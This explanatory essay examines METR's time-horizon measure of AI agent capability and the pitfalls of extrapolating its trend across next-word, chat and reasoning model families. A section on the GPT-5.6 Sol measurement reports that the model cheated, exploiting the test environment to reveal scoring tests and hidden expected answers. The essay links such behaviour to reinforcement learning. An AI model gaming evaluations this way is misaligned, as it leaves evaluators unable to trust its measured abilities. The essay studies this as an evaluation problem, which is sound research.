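# Extrapolating time-horizon trends for AI agents across different kinds of model

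## What the time-horizon curve shows and which systems are on it

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since kept a public chart of time horizons against release dates. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is at the bottom left with a horizon of two seconds. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards is a doubling, the best systems in between lie close to a straight line. Forecasters extend that line to predict when agents will be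 able to do weeks or months of human work.

The earliest systems on the curve only predicted the next word of a text, later ones had learned to follow instructions, and recent ones write out long chains of reasoning before they act. A forecaster who extrapolates a single trend from all of them assumes either that these changes didn't affect the growth in time horizons, or that more such changes will keep coming at the same pace.

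### How a horizon is obtained

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and METR has largely kept to it. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt.) Where no reliable timing exists, METR estimates the human time.

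Agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each. Every run counts as a success or a failure; where a task yields a graded score, a threshold set at human performance divides the one from the other. For each agent separately, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time of the task:

log-odds of success = a − b · log2(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. The log-odds equal a on a one-minute task, since log2(1) is zero, and fall by b each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so a = b · log2(t), and the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

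An agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^7, or 128 minutes. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds of success equal ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.386, so log2(t) = (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69 and the horizon is about 26 minutes. The same curve gives the agent a 98.5% chance of success on a one-minute task and about 24% on an eight-hour task. The agent therefore fails at some tasks shorter than 128 minutes and succeeds at some longer ones.

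The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 2^(1.386/b), so it depends only on b. Here it is about 5, and with a steeper curve, where b = 1, it would be 2.6. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the models they tested, but that both had almost the same doubling time, 204 days against 207. If newer models had much steeper or much flatter curves than older ones, the two doubling times would have differed more.

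Kwa and colleagues write the equation as p = σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ is the logistic function and the horizon h is estimated directly. This is the same curve, with b in place of β and a equal to b · log2(h). They borrowed the form from item-response theory, the statistics of school and aptitude tests, but gave each agent its own slope, whereas the standard two-parameter model gives one to each question. METR also fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time, instead of estimating it from test-takers' answers as test statisticians do. This lets the horizon be expressed in human time and keeps each agent's horizon from depending on which other agents took the test. It also makes the result depend heavily on the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that the fit treats these times as exactly known,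 and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether difficulty for an AI rises evenly with their logarithm.

METR gets the doubling time from a second fit, the best-fitting straight line through the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon plotted against its release date. A model counts as frontier if it has the highest score of all models released up to that date. If the line rises by 1.7 doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/1.7, or about seven months.

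METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it measures new systems, addresses common misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success on individual tasks varies. For example, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task must also be a single piece of work that nobody could split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The human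 times are based on a skilled newcomer, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already on the project.

### The study of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a set of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven are machine-learning research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, each with a nominal length of eight hours. The team wrote the remaining 66 for the study and called them software atomic actions (SWAA). These take people between one and 30 seconds.

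The tasks vary widely in how long they take a person. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to infer from examples the rules for converting one data format into another, and write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests share-trading strategies, aiming for a thirtyfold gain. Code scores every task automatically.

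GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not complete any of the longer tasks, so without the short SWAA tasks their horizons would have been unmeasurable and the curve would have begun around 2023. The lower end of the curve therefore depends on one-step questions, while the upper end depends on projects with many steps. Kwa and colleagues note a visible jump in success rates at the boundary between the two sets of tasks.

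The human times are based on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. They earned bonuses for success and for speed. METR's own staff attempted the SWAA tasks and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. They used special software to avoid a few seconds of overhead, which would have distorted the timing of a two-second task. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time instead.

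HCAST and SWAA contain families of closely related tasks, so the fit weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. To measure uncertainty, the team repeated the fit 10,000 times, each time resampling task families, tasks within families and runs within tasks.

The first version of the study covered models from GPT-2 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which had a horizon of just under an hour. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 adds OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes, and gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The o3 point lies above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), which led Kwa and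 colleagues to suggest that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's later estimates of the doubling time in recent years are indeed shorter, at 131 days for models released since 2023.

The interval around any single model's horizon is much wider than the one around the slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on these tasks could be anywhere from 28 to 94 minutes. Most of that uncertainty is common to all the models. A set of tasks that happened to be easy for AI agents would raise every horizon together and leave the slope roughly unchanged, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one point. Their argument does not cover an error that affects one kind of model but not another.

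METR has since changed the tasks twice. Its January 2026 revision, TH1.1, has 228 tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with tasks that are far longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

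### The kinds of system on the curve

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are plain next-word predictors that OpenAI did not train to carry out requests. A tester has to present the task as a text whose natural continuation is the answer, usually with a few solved examples first. Both models make poor agents. When the testing software reminded the GPT-3 model of the format for issuing a command, the model produced a list of plausible commands in the wrong format. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to run in that software, so Kwa and colleagues entered a zero for it on every HCAST and RE-Bench task.

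Chat models start from the same kind of predictor. Their developers train them further on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's judgements of which responses are better. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are chat models. GPT-3.5 is a borderline case. One early version was mainly a predictor of computer code, and another had some training in following instructions. OpenAI had withdrawn the early versions by the time of the study, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later substitute, which OpenAI had advertised as equivalent, and plotted it at the old release date. They did the same for GPT-3.

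Reasoning models have had a further stage of training, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Such a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers or acts, so it uses much more computation on each problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model on METR's curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a hybrid whose users can switch the long reasoning on or off.

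| System | Release | Kind | 50% horizon on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | next-word predictor | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | chat | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | chat | 8.6 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | chat | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | chat | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | chat | 18 minutes |
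| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | chat | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | reasoning | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | reasoning (hybrid) | 56 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | reasoning | 94 to 110 minutes |

The figures come from Kwa and colleagues and from METR's later table for the same tasks, which give different values for o3. Among the chat models alone, the time horizon rises more than fivefold, from 5.4 minutes to 29.

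All the models from GPT-3 onwards did the longer tasks inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. METR used a basic scaffold for most of the systems in the study. It works in a loop: the model writes some reasoning and one command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. The scaffold also trims the growing record to fit the amount of text the model can read at once. A point on the curve therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. METR used different scaffolds for o1-preview and o1, which used tools poorly in the basic loop. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of the data by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the change as slight.

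People often loosely call these kinds of model different architectures. In machine learning, an architecture is the design of the network, meaning what the layers compute and how they connect. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both transformers, a design from 2017, and so are their successors, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Public information suggests that reasoning models differ from earlier chat models mainly in how developers train them and in how much computation they use when they run. The clearest example comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. It made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base network behind its non-reasoning model V3, and METR has measured both R1 and V3.

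Outsiders know much less about the models at the top of the curve. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, detailed design, training data and training computation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the network design of its leading reasoning models, or how much of the training computation went into reinforcement learning. The design could have changed at the same time as the training, and nobody outside the companies could separate the effects. "Model family" is the safer term for a group of systems built on the same recipe.

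The model families also appear on the chart in sequence. All the frontier points before September 2024 belong to predictors and chat models, while METR's additions since the summer of 2025 are almost all reasoning models, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the enlarged task suite of January 2026, partly because they would have needed a heavily altered scaffold, so the current chart keeps their old values. Because release date, model family and, at the lower end, method of measurement change together, steady progress over the years and a gain from a new recipe can look much the same on the chart.

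### A toy example of two families

A new model family can raise the level of the time-horizon curve without changing its growth rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that family A starts with a horizon of 4 minutes that doubles every 12 months, reaching 11.3 minutes at month 18. Family B, built with a new recipe, appears that month with a horizon four times as long, 45.3 minutes. Its horizon also doubles every 12 months, so it reaches 90.5 minutes at month 30.

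A forecaster who doesn't know that the systems belong to two families would draw a line from the first point of A to the latest point of B. Along that line, the horizon grows from 4 minutes to 90.5 minutes in 30 months. That is 4.5 doublings, or one every 6.7 months, although neither family ever grew at that rate.

| Month | Family A | Family B | Single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 min | – | 4 min |
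| 18 | 11.3 min | 45.3 min | 26 min |
| 30 | 22.6 min | 90.5 min | 90.5 min |
| 54 (projected) | 90.5 min | 6 hours | 18 hours |

Extending the single line another 24 months gives a time horizon of about 18 hours. At its own rate, Family B's horizon doubles twice in that time and reaches 6 hours. The forecasts differ threefold after two years, although both start from the same horizon today.

More data points alone would not expose the error. Suppose family A releases models at months 0, 6 and 12 and family B at months 18, 24 and 30, all exactly on their own family's line. A least-squares fit through the six gives a doubling time of 5.9 months and an R² of 0.93, meaning that the straight line accounts for 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for their exponential fit. That rules out many other shapes, such as linear growth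 in minutes, but a staircase with modest steps can come close to the same R².

The single line could still be right in the long run, but only if a similar jump arrives about every 30 months. Of its 4.5 doublings, 2.5 came from steady growth within the families and 2 from the jump between them. If another fourfold jump starts a third family at month 48, thirty months after the first jump, that family reaches 34 hours by month 60, which matches the single line. Without that jump, family B reaches 8.5 hours at month 60. The record contains only one jump, so there is no interval between jumps from which to judge whether another is due.

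On the real curve, o1's time horizon is 39 minutes and that of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet released two months earlier is 29 minutes, a much smaller step than fourfold. A new training method may also change the growth rate, not just the level. Kwa and colleagues considered both possibilities for training models to act as agents, which may explain the faster growth since 2024. Such training could have produced a one-time gain from the easiest improvements, after which growth would slow, but they thought it more likely to raise the growth rate above the 2019 to 2024 trend.

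## Checking that different kinds of model were tested alike

On METR's curve, the time horizon rises by about a third from the last leading chat model to o1. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third when METR ran the same tasks on different test software. Differences in testing can therefore affect measured horizons as much as differences between model families do. The trend line will be too steep if the test conditions help newer models more than older ones, and too flat if the reverse is true.

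### The oldest models

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 account for the first four years of the curve, and none of them was given the same test as later agents. METR entered scores of zero for GPT-2 on the longer tasks, which could make the curve too steep. The model used in place of GPT-3 struggled with the command format. With a scaffold designed for next-word predictors, it might have completed a few of the easiest agent tasks, and perhaps GPT-2 could have too.

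The substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are plotted at the originals' release dates, so they could make the curve too flat if they were better than the originals. Lucky guesses have the same effect. Some of the short tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and METR's formula has no term for guessing. Kwa and colleagues say that the omission affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change their results.

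An error in GPT-2's horizon could change the estimated doubling time, and a line through just GPT-2 and o3 shows roughly by how much. Their horizons of 2 seconds and 110 minutes are 11.7 doublings and about 2,250 days apart, which gives a doubling time of 193 days. It would be 232 days if GPT-2's true horizon were 8 seconds, and 165 days if it were half a second. A fit through all the models would change less, because the other points also affect the slope.

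METR reports that leaving out all three of the oldest models shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165 on the original tasks, and from 196 to 131 on the TH1.1 tasks. In a similar check without the short tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than over the whole period, and took this as agreement between the two trends. Growth may really have sped up since 2023, so the gap does not prove the old points wrong. But a forecast from the long-run slope, unlike one from the slope since 2023, relies on three models that METR could not test properly.

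Starting the trend in 2023 can also mislead, because the slope will be too steep if METR's TH1.1 estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 are too low. Those estimates, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, are 35% and 57% below the original ones. They fall just inside a gap in the original suite, where most of the short tasks take people between 2 and 15 seconds and most of the HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, with few tasks in between.

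### Scaffolds and test software

In the original study, the chat models ran in METR's basic scaffold, called Modular. o1 ran in Triframe, which gives the model more chances to choose a good command. At each step the model writes a plan, proposes three commands using the plan and three without it, and scores all six. The scaffold then runs the highest-scoring command.

This arrangement may have raised o1's score relative to the chat models, which would exaggerate the step between the families. But in the basic loop, o1's trouble with tools would have kept its score below its real ability. Kwa and colleagues also tuned the models unequally, spending two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and making at most minor changes for the others. This favoured 2024 models over GPT-4, which could make the recent slope too steep, but it didn't favour only reasoning models,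 since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a chat model.

Scaffolds have mattered less for recent models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the general scaffolds with two commercial coding products, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop much like Modular, and ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. When METR recalculated the horizons many times on resampled data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

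This may be partly because companies build such products for use alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the last step before noticing that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The comparison covers two recent models, so it cannot show how much GPT-4 would have gained from a better scaffold. Preliminary runs suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks. It therefore treats the models alike in that each gets a scaffold that suits it, although the scaffolds differ.

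METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. The original study used Vivaria, which METR built in 2023, and TH1.1 uses Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the original tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
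| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

By these figures, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 31 times GPT-4o's in Vivaria and 45 times in Inspect. However, most of the differences between Vivaria and Inspect are within the noise. Only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. GPT-4o is a chat model and o3 is a reasoning model, so the change did not clearly favour either family. On the enlarged set of tasks, METR ran three models in both Vivaria and Inspect, and each model's two horizons differed by at most three minutes.

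Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions while GPT-4's fell, which shortened the doubling time since 2023. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, so a forecaster who uses old values for the rest should expect a somewhat different slope than the new values alone would give.

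### Larger budgets for reasoning models

Reasoning models' extra computation on each task costs money because developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and long reasoning produces many tokens. In the scaffold comparison, METR allowed Claude Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens and GPT-5 up to 16 million. A rise in the horizon can come from a better model, a larger token budget, or a model that has learned to use a larger budget.

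The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argues that growing budgets explain part of the trend. He notes that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold in size and generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Large gains in efficiency have offset some of this growth. To measure the net effect, he proposes an hourly cost, which is the price of running an agent on a task as long as its 50% horizon, divided by that length in human hours. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and run costs both triple in a year, but if run costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become more expensive relative to people even as their horizons lengthen.

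Ord first asked METR for its total spending on each model. METR told him that these totals would be misleading, because it keeps adding computation until a model's performance levels off, and sometimes goes far past that point. He instead used a chart METR had published with its GPT-5 evaluation, which plots the horizon each agent reaches against the money spent per task.

For each agent he marked the point with the lowest hourly cost. That cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs rise steeply beyond that point. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so making the horizon 2.7 times as long raises the price of one attempt about 25 times, from about $10 to $240. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour, and half of its attempts fail.

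Agents on the chart with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that "unsustainably increasing inference compute" drives part of METR's trend (inference is running a model after it has been trained). He notes that the chart covers few models and that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so their true costs may be several times lower. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between these models and the rest. It also shows o1 ahead of o3 and GPT-5 when the token budget is small, so the ranking of the models can depend on the budget.

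METR's evidence that agents are cheap predates Ord's essay. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer paid about $144 an hour would have cost. Their finding and Ord's can both be true, because they counted successes on tasks of every length, including many short ones, while Ord's highest figures apply to tasks at the limit of an agent's ability. Half of the attempts fail at that limit, so a success costs about twice as much as a single attempt.

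*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes Ord's conclusion. It points out that a two-hour task costs more than a one-hour task for people as well. If an agent spends $5 on the shorter task and $10 on the longer one, its cost has doubled but has not changed relative to human labour. Larger budgets become a problem only if agents reach longer horizons by spending a growing fraction of the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was not of this kind, but its charts use invented data. Ord's hourly cost already corrects for task length, so the disagreement is about what the costs have been, and better data could settle it.

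The high cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly once a model has reached it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

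Smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, more concise reasoning and better chips all contribute to the fall. The fall may be slower for real work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained this way do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere.

At Epoch AI's rates of price decline, o3's $350 an hour would drop to the human price of $120 in six to eight months. High launch costs would then mainly delay the date when agents become affordable, and would change the slope of that trend only if the delay kept growing. Ord's point about METR's curve still applies, however, because METR plots each model's performance at release on a generous budget. If the cost per human hour at that level of performance has risen over time, METR's line is steeper than it would be at constant cost.

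### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not obtain a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in ReAct.

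METR's usual rule is to mark such runs as failures. It also calculated what the horizon would be under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the TH1.1 rate since 2023. Long tasks largely determine where a strong model's fitted curve crosses 50%, and discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative of these tasks. Counting those runs as successes leaves too few failures on long tasks to bring the curve down, and pushes the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

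Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure makes its time horizon too low if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success makes the horizon too high if it could not have. Discarding such runs is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not solve, and nobody knows whether it does.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR used the trend to reach this conclusion, the conclusion cannot also be used as evidence that the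 trend has continued. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Reinforcement learning may make reasoning models more likely to cheat than chat models. If the program that checks answers during training has a flaw, an answer that exploits it earns the same reward as an honest solution, and over many attempts the model can learn to look for such flaws. A chat model gets less practice at this, though it can still learn to produce answers that only look right.

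There is little direct evidence for the link. A commenter in an online discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* attributed recent models' tendency to use such exploits to reinforcement learning, but offered this as an intuition rather than a test result. Ability may also be part of the explanation, since finding hidden test code takes skill that GPT-4 may have lacked. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

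In the original study, models sometimes got around a ban on certain programming tools in one machine-learning task, but Kwa and colleagues judged that this did not meaningfully affect their results. If reasoning models do cheat more, METR's usual rule lowers their measured horizons and makes the recent slope too flat. Undetected cheating raises their measured horizons and makes the slope too steep. METR searches runs with language models and keywords and has several people review the suspicious ones, but it cannot count the cheating that this process misses.

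### Plotting only frontier models

Fitting the trend only to frontier models suits a forecaster who wants to know what the best available agent can do, since including small, cheap models would lower the line. It also changes which model families affect the slope. A chat model released in 2025 could have improved on its predecessors at the old rate and still be left out of the fit because a reasoning model had already scored higher. The line follows whichever family is ahead, so it includes the jump when one family overtakes another but not the later growth of the family that fell behind.

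Selecting the highest scores also favours lucky measurements, because a model is more likely to set a record if chance has raised its result. This bias steepens the slope only if it grows over time, for example because METR tests more models each year. Suppose that several equally good models come out at the same time, and that their measured horizons vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The best of two would on average appear 0.28 doublings too high, and the best of five 0.58. Going from two models to five over three years would then add only 0.3 doublings to a trend that rises by more than eight in that time, at 131 days per doubling. Errors that all the models share do not add to this bias.

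The choice of models to test affects the current chart more. On the original tasks, 17 of METR's 33 models were frontier models. On TH1.1, 11 of 14 are, because METR often did not retest models that were far behind the frontier when they came out. Most of the selection therefore happened before anyone fitted a line, and the three other models are too few for a fit to all 14 to show how the selection changed the slope.

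METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. Its web page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. If one of them would have set a record, the chart won't show that progress until METR measures a later model, and a line fitted in the meantime will be too flat at its end.

### A checklist for comparability

A forecaster can test most of these conditions with METR's public data and evaluation reports:

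1. Fit the line again without the models that METR could not test directly. If the doubling time changes by more than a few weeks, report both values.
2. Find out which scaffold each model used. Where the scaffold changes at the same point as the model family, look for a model that ran in both.
3. Use horizons from a single version of the tasks, or mark the points that come from an older one.
4. Compare models at the same cost per human hour as well as at their best performance.
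5. Ask for the horizon with cheating runs counted as failures, as successes and not at all. If the results are several doublings apart, leave the model out of the fit.
6. Plot every tested model by family before removing those that were not at the frontier, and list the major releases that have no measurement.

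## Checking that equal steps on the scale mean equal gains

Even agents that took the same test under the same conditions can be hard to compare. METR's chart shows every doubling of the time horizon as the same height, whether from 3 minutes to 6 minutes or from 3 hours to 6 hours. A straight line shows steady progress only if each doubling requires the same gain in ability. Whether it does depends on how much harder tasks become for an AI agent as they take people longer.

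If difficulty rises slowly over some range of task lengths, a small improvement will carry an agent across the whole range, and the chart will show a burst of progress. If difficulty rises steeply, even a large improvement will barely increase the agent's time horizon. Either result could be mistaken for the effect of a new model family released at the same time.

### Converting human time into difficulty

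In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by the same amount with each doubling of human time, for short and long tasks alike. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and let the data determine how difficulty varies with human time. They compare their models with a shared-slope version of METR's formula, in which b is the same for all agents. Their Model 1 keeps the shared slope and replaces the logarithm of human time with a curve f:

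log-odds of success = a − b · f(log2(t))

Here a is the agent's ability. The curve f is a spline, a smooth line made of joined cubic pieces, and it can never fall, so a longer task never counts as easier on average. All 26 AIs share the same curve. The steeper f is, the more extra length adds to a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fix f to equal log2(t) at the shortest and longest tasks, because otherwise one could stretch f and shrink b without changing any prediction.

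Two tasks that take a person equally long can still differ greatly in difficulty. Model 2 therefore gives each task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = f(log2(t)) + task-family effect + task effect

The task-family effect raises or lowers the difficulty of a group of closely related tasks together, and the task effect applies to a single task. Both effects average zero, and their typical size can change with human time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate an agent's success rate at a given task length by averaging over Model 2's full distribution of difficulties at that length.

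Model 2 also accounts for the similarity between an agent's repeated runs on the same task. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but in METR's data 83% are. Eight successes on one task are therefore weaker evidence of ability than eight successes on different tasks, so Model 2 gives them less weight.

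A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as closely as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until they had held out each group once. They kept each family in a single group because the result on one task helps predict the result on a near-copy, which would have made the test too easy. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of them based directly on the 50% and 80% horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways.

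Models 1 and 2 did better than the shared-slope formula on all 12 resulting measures, and the shared-slope formula did better than METR's original on 11 of them. Much of the improvement comes from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones the three curves nearly coincide. This evidence therefore makes a good case for a bent f in the GPT-4 era but gives little reason to revise the horizons of recent agents.

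### The flat region from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means that in METR's suite, a half-hour task is only a little harder for an AI than a two-minute one. So increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

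Some invented numbers show how this would distort a trend. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of human time inside the flat region and by one unit outside it, and that agents gain one unit of ability every six months. A tenfold increase in human time is 3.32 doublings. Going from 3 to 30 minutes, inside the flat region, then takes 0.66 units, or four months, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, outside it, takes 3.32 units, or 20 months. Someone who saw only the horizons would conclude that progress had slowed to a fifth of its former rate, even though ability had grown at a constant rate.

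The flat region matters for comparing model families because, on the original tasks, the chat models' whole rise from GPT-4 to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet took place within it, and o1 came just beyond it. The growth rate among chat models therefore comes from the part of the scale where human time is the poorest guide to difficulty, so the flat region may also have contributed to the apparent bend in 2024.

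Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that a scale of this kind needs. Predictiveness means that the time a task takes a human predicts how difficult it is for an AI. Comparability means that the same ratio of human times corresponds to the same difference in difficulty, whether the tasks are short or long. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, unlike in some other domains. But it predicts difficulty only weakly among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so comparability fails in that range.

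METR's published chart is less affected by this than one would expect. Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched the abilities from Model 2 to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons, and the match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996. The abilities are visibly closer to METR's horizons than Model 2's own horizons are.

An agent's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, from one second to 30 hours, and the flat region covers only a small part of that range. A straight-line formula can therefore rank and space the agents about correctly, but it makes errors when it converts ability into minutes. METR's chart is in effect a chart of ability with minutes marked on its axis, and the marks between 2 and 30 minutes are in the wrong places. For some of the AIs in this range, the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. Equal steps on the chart are still close to equal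 gains in ability, at least as Model 2 measures it. A forecaster can still use the slope, but an early model's horizon of, say, 9 minutes is not reliable as a literal human time.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They fitted their models without release dates, so the method does not force the points to form a line when plotted against time. The exact shape of the growth remains uncertain, however. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item-response model to the same tasks and found that four trend shapes matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

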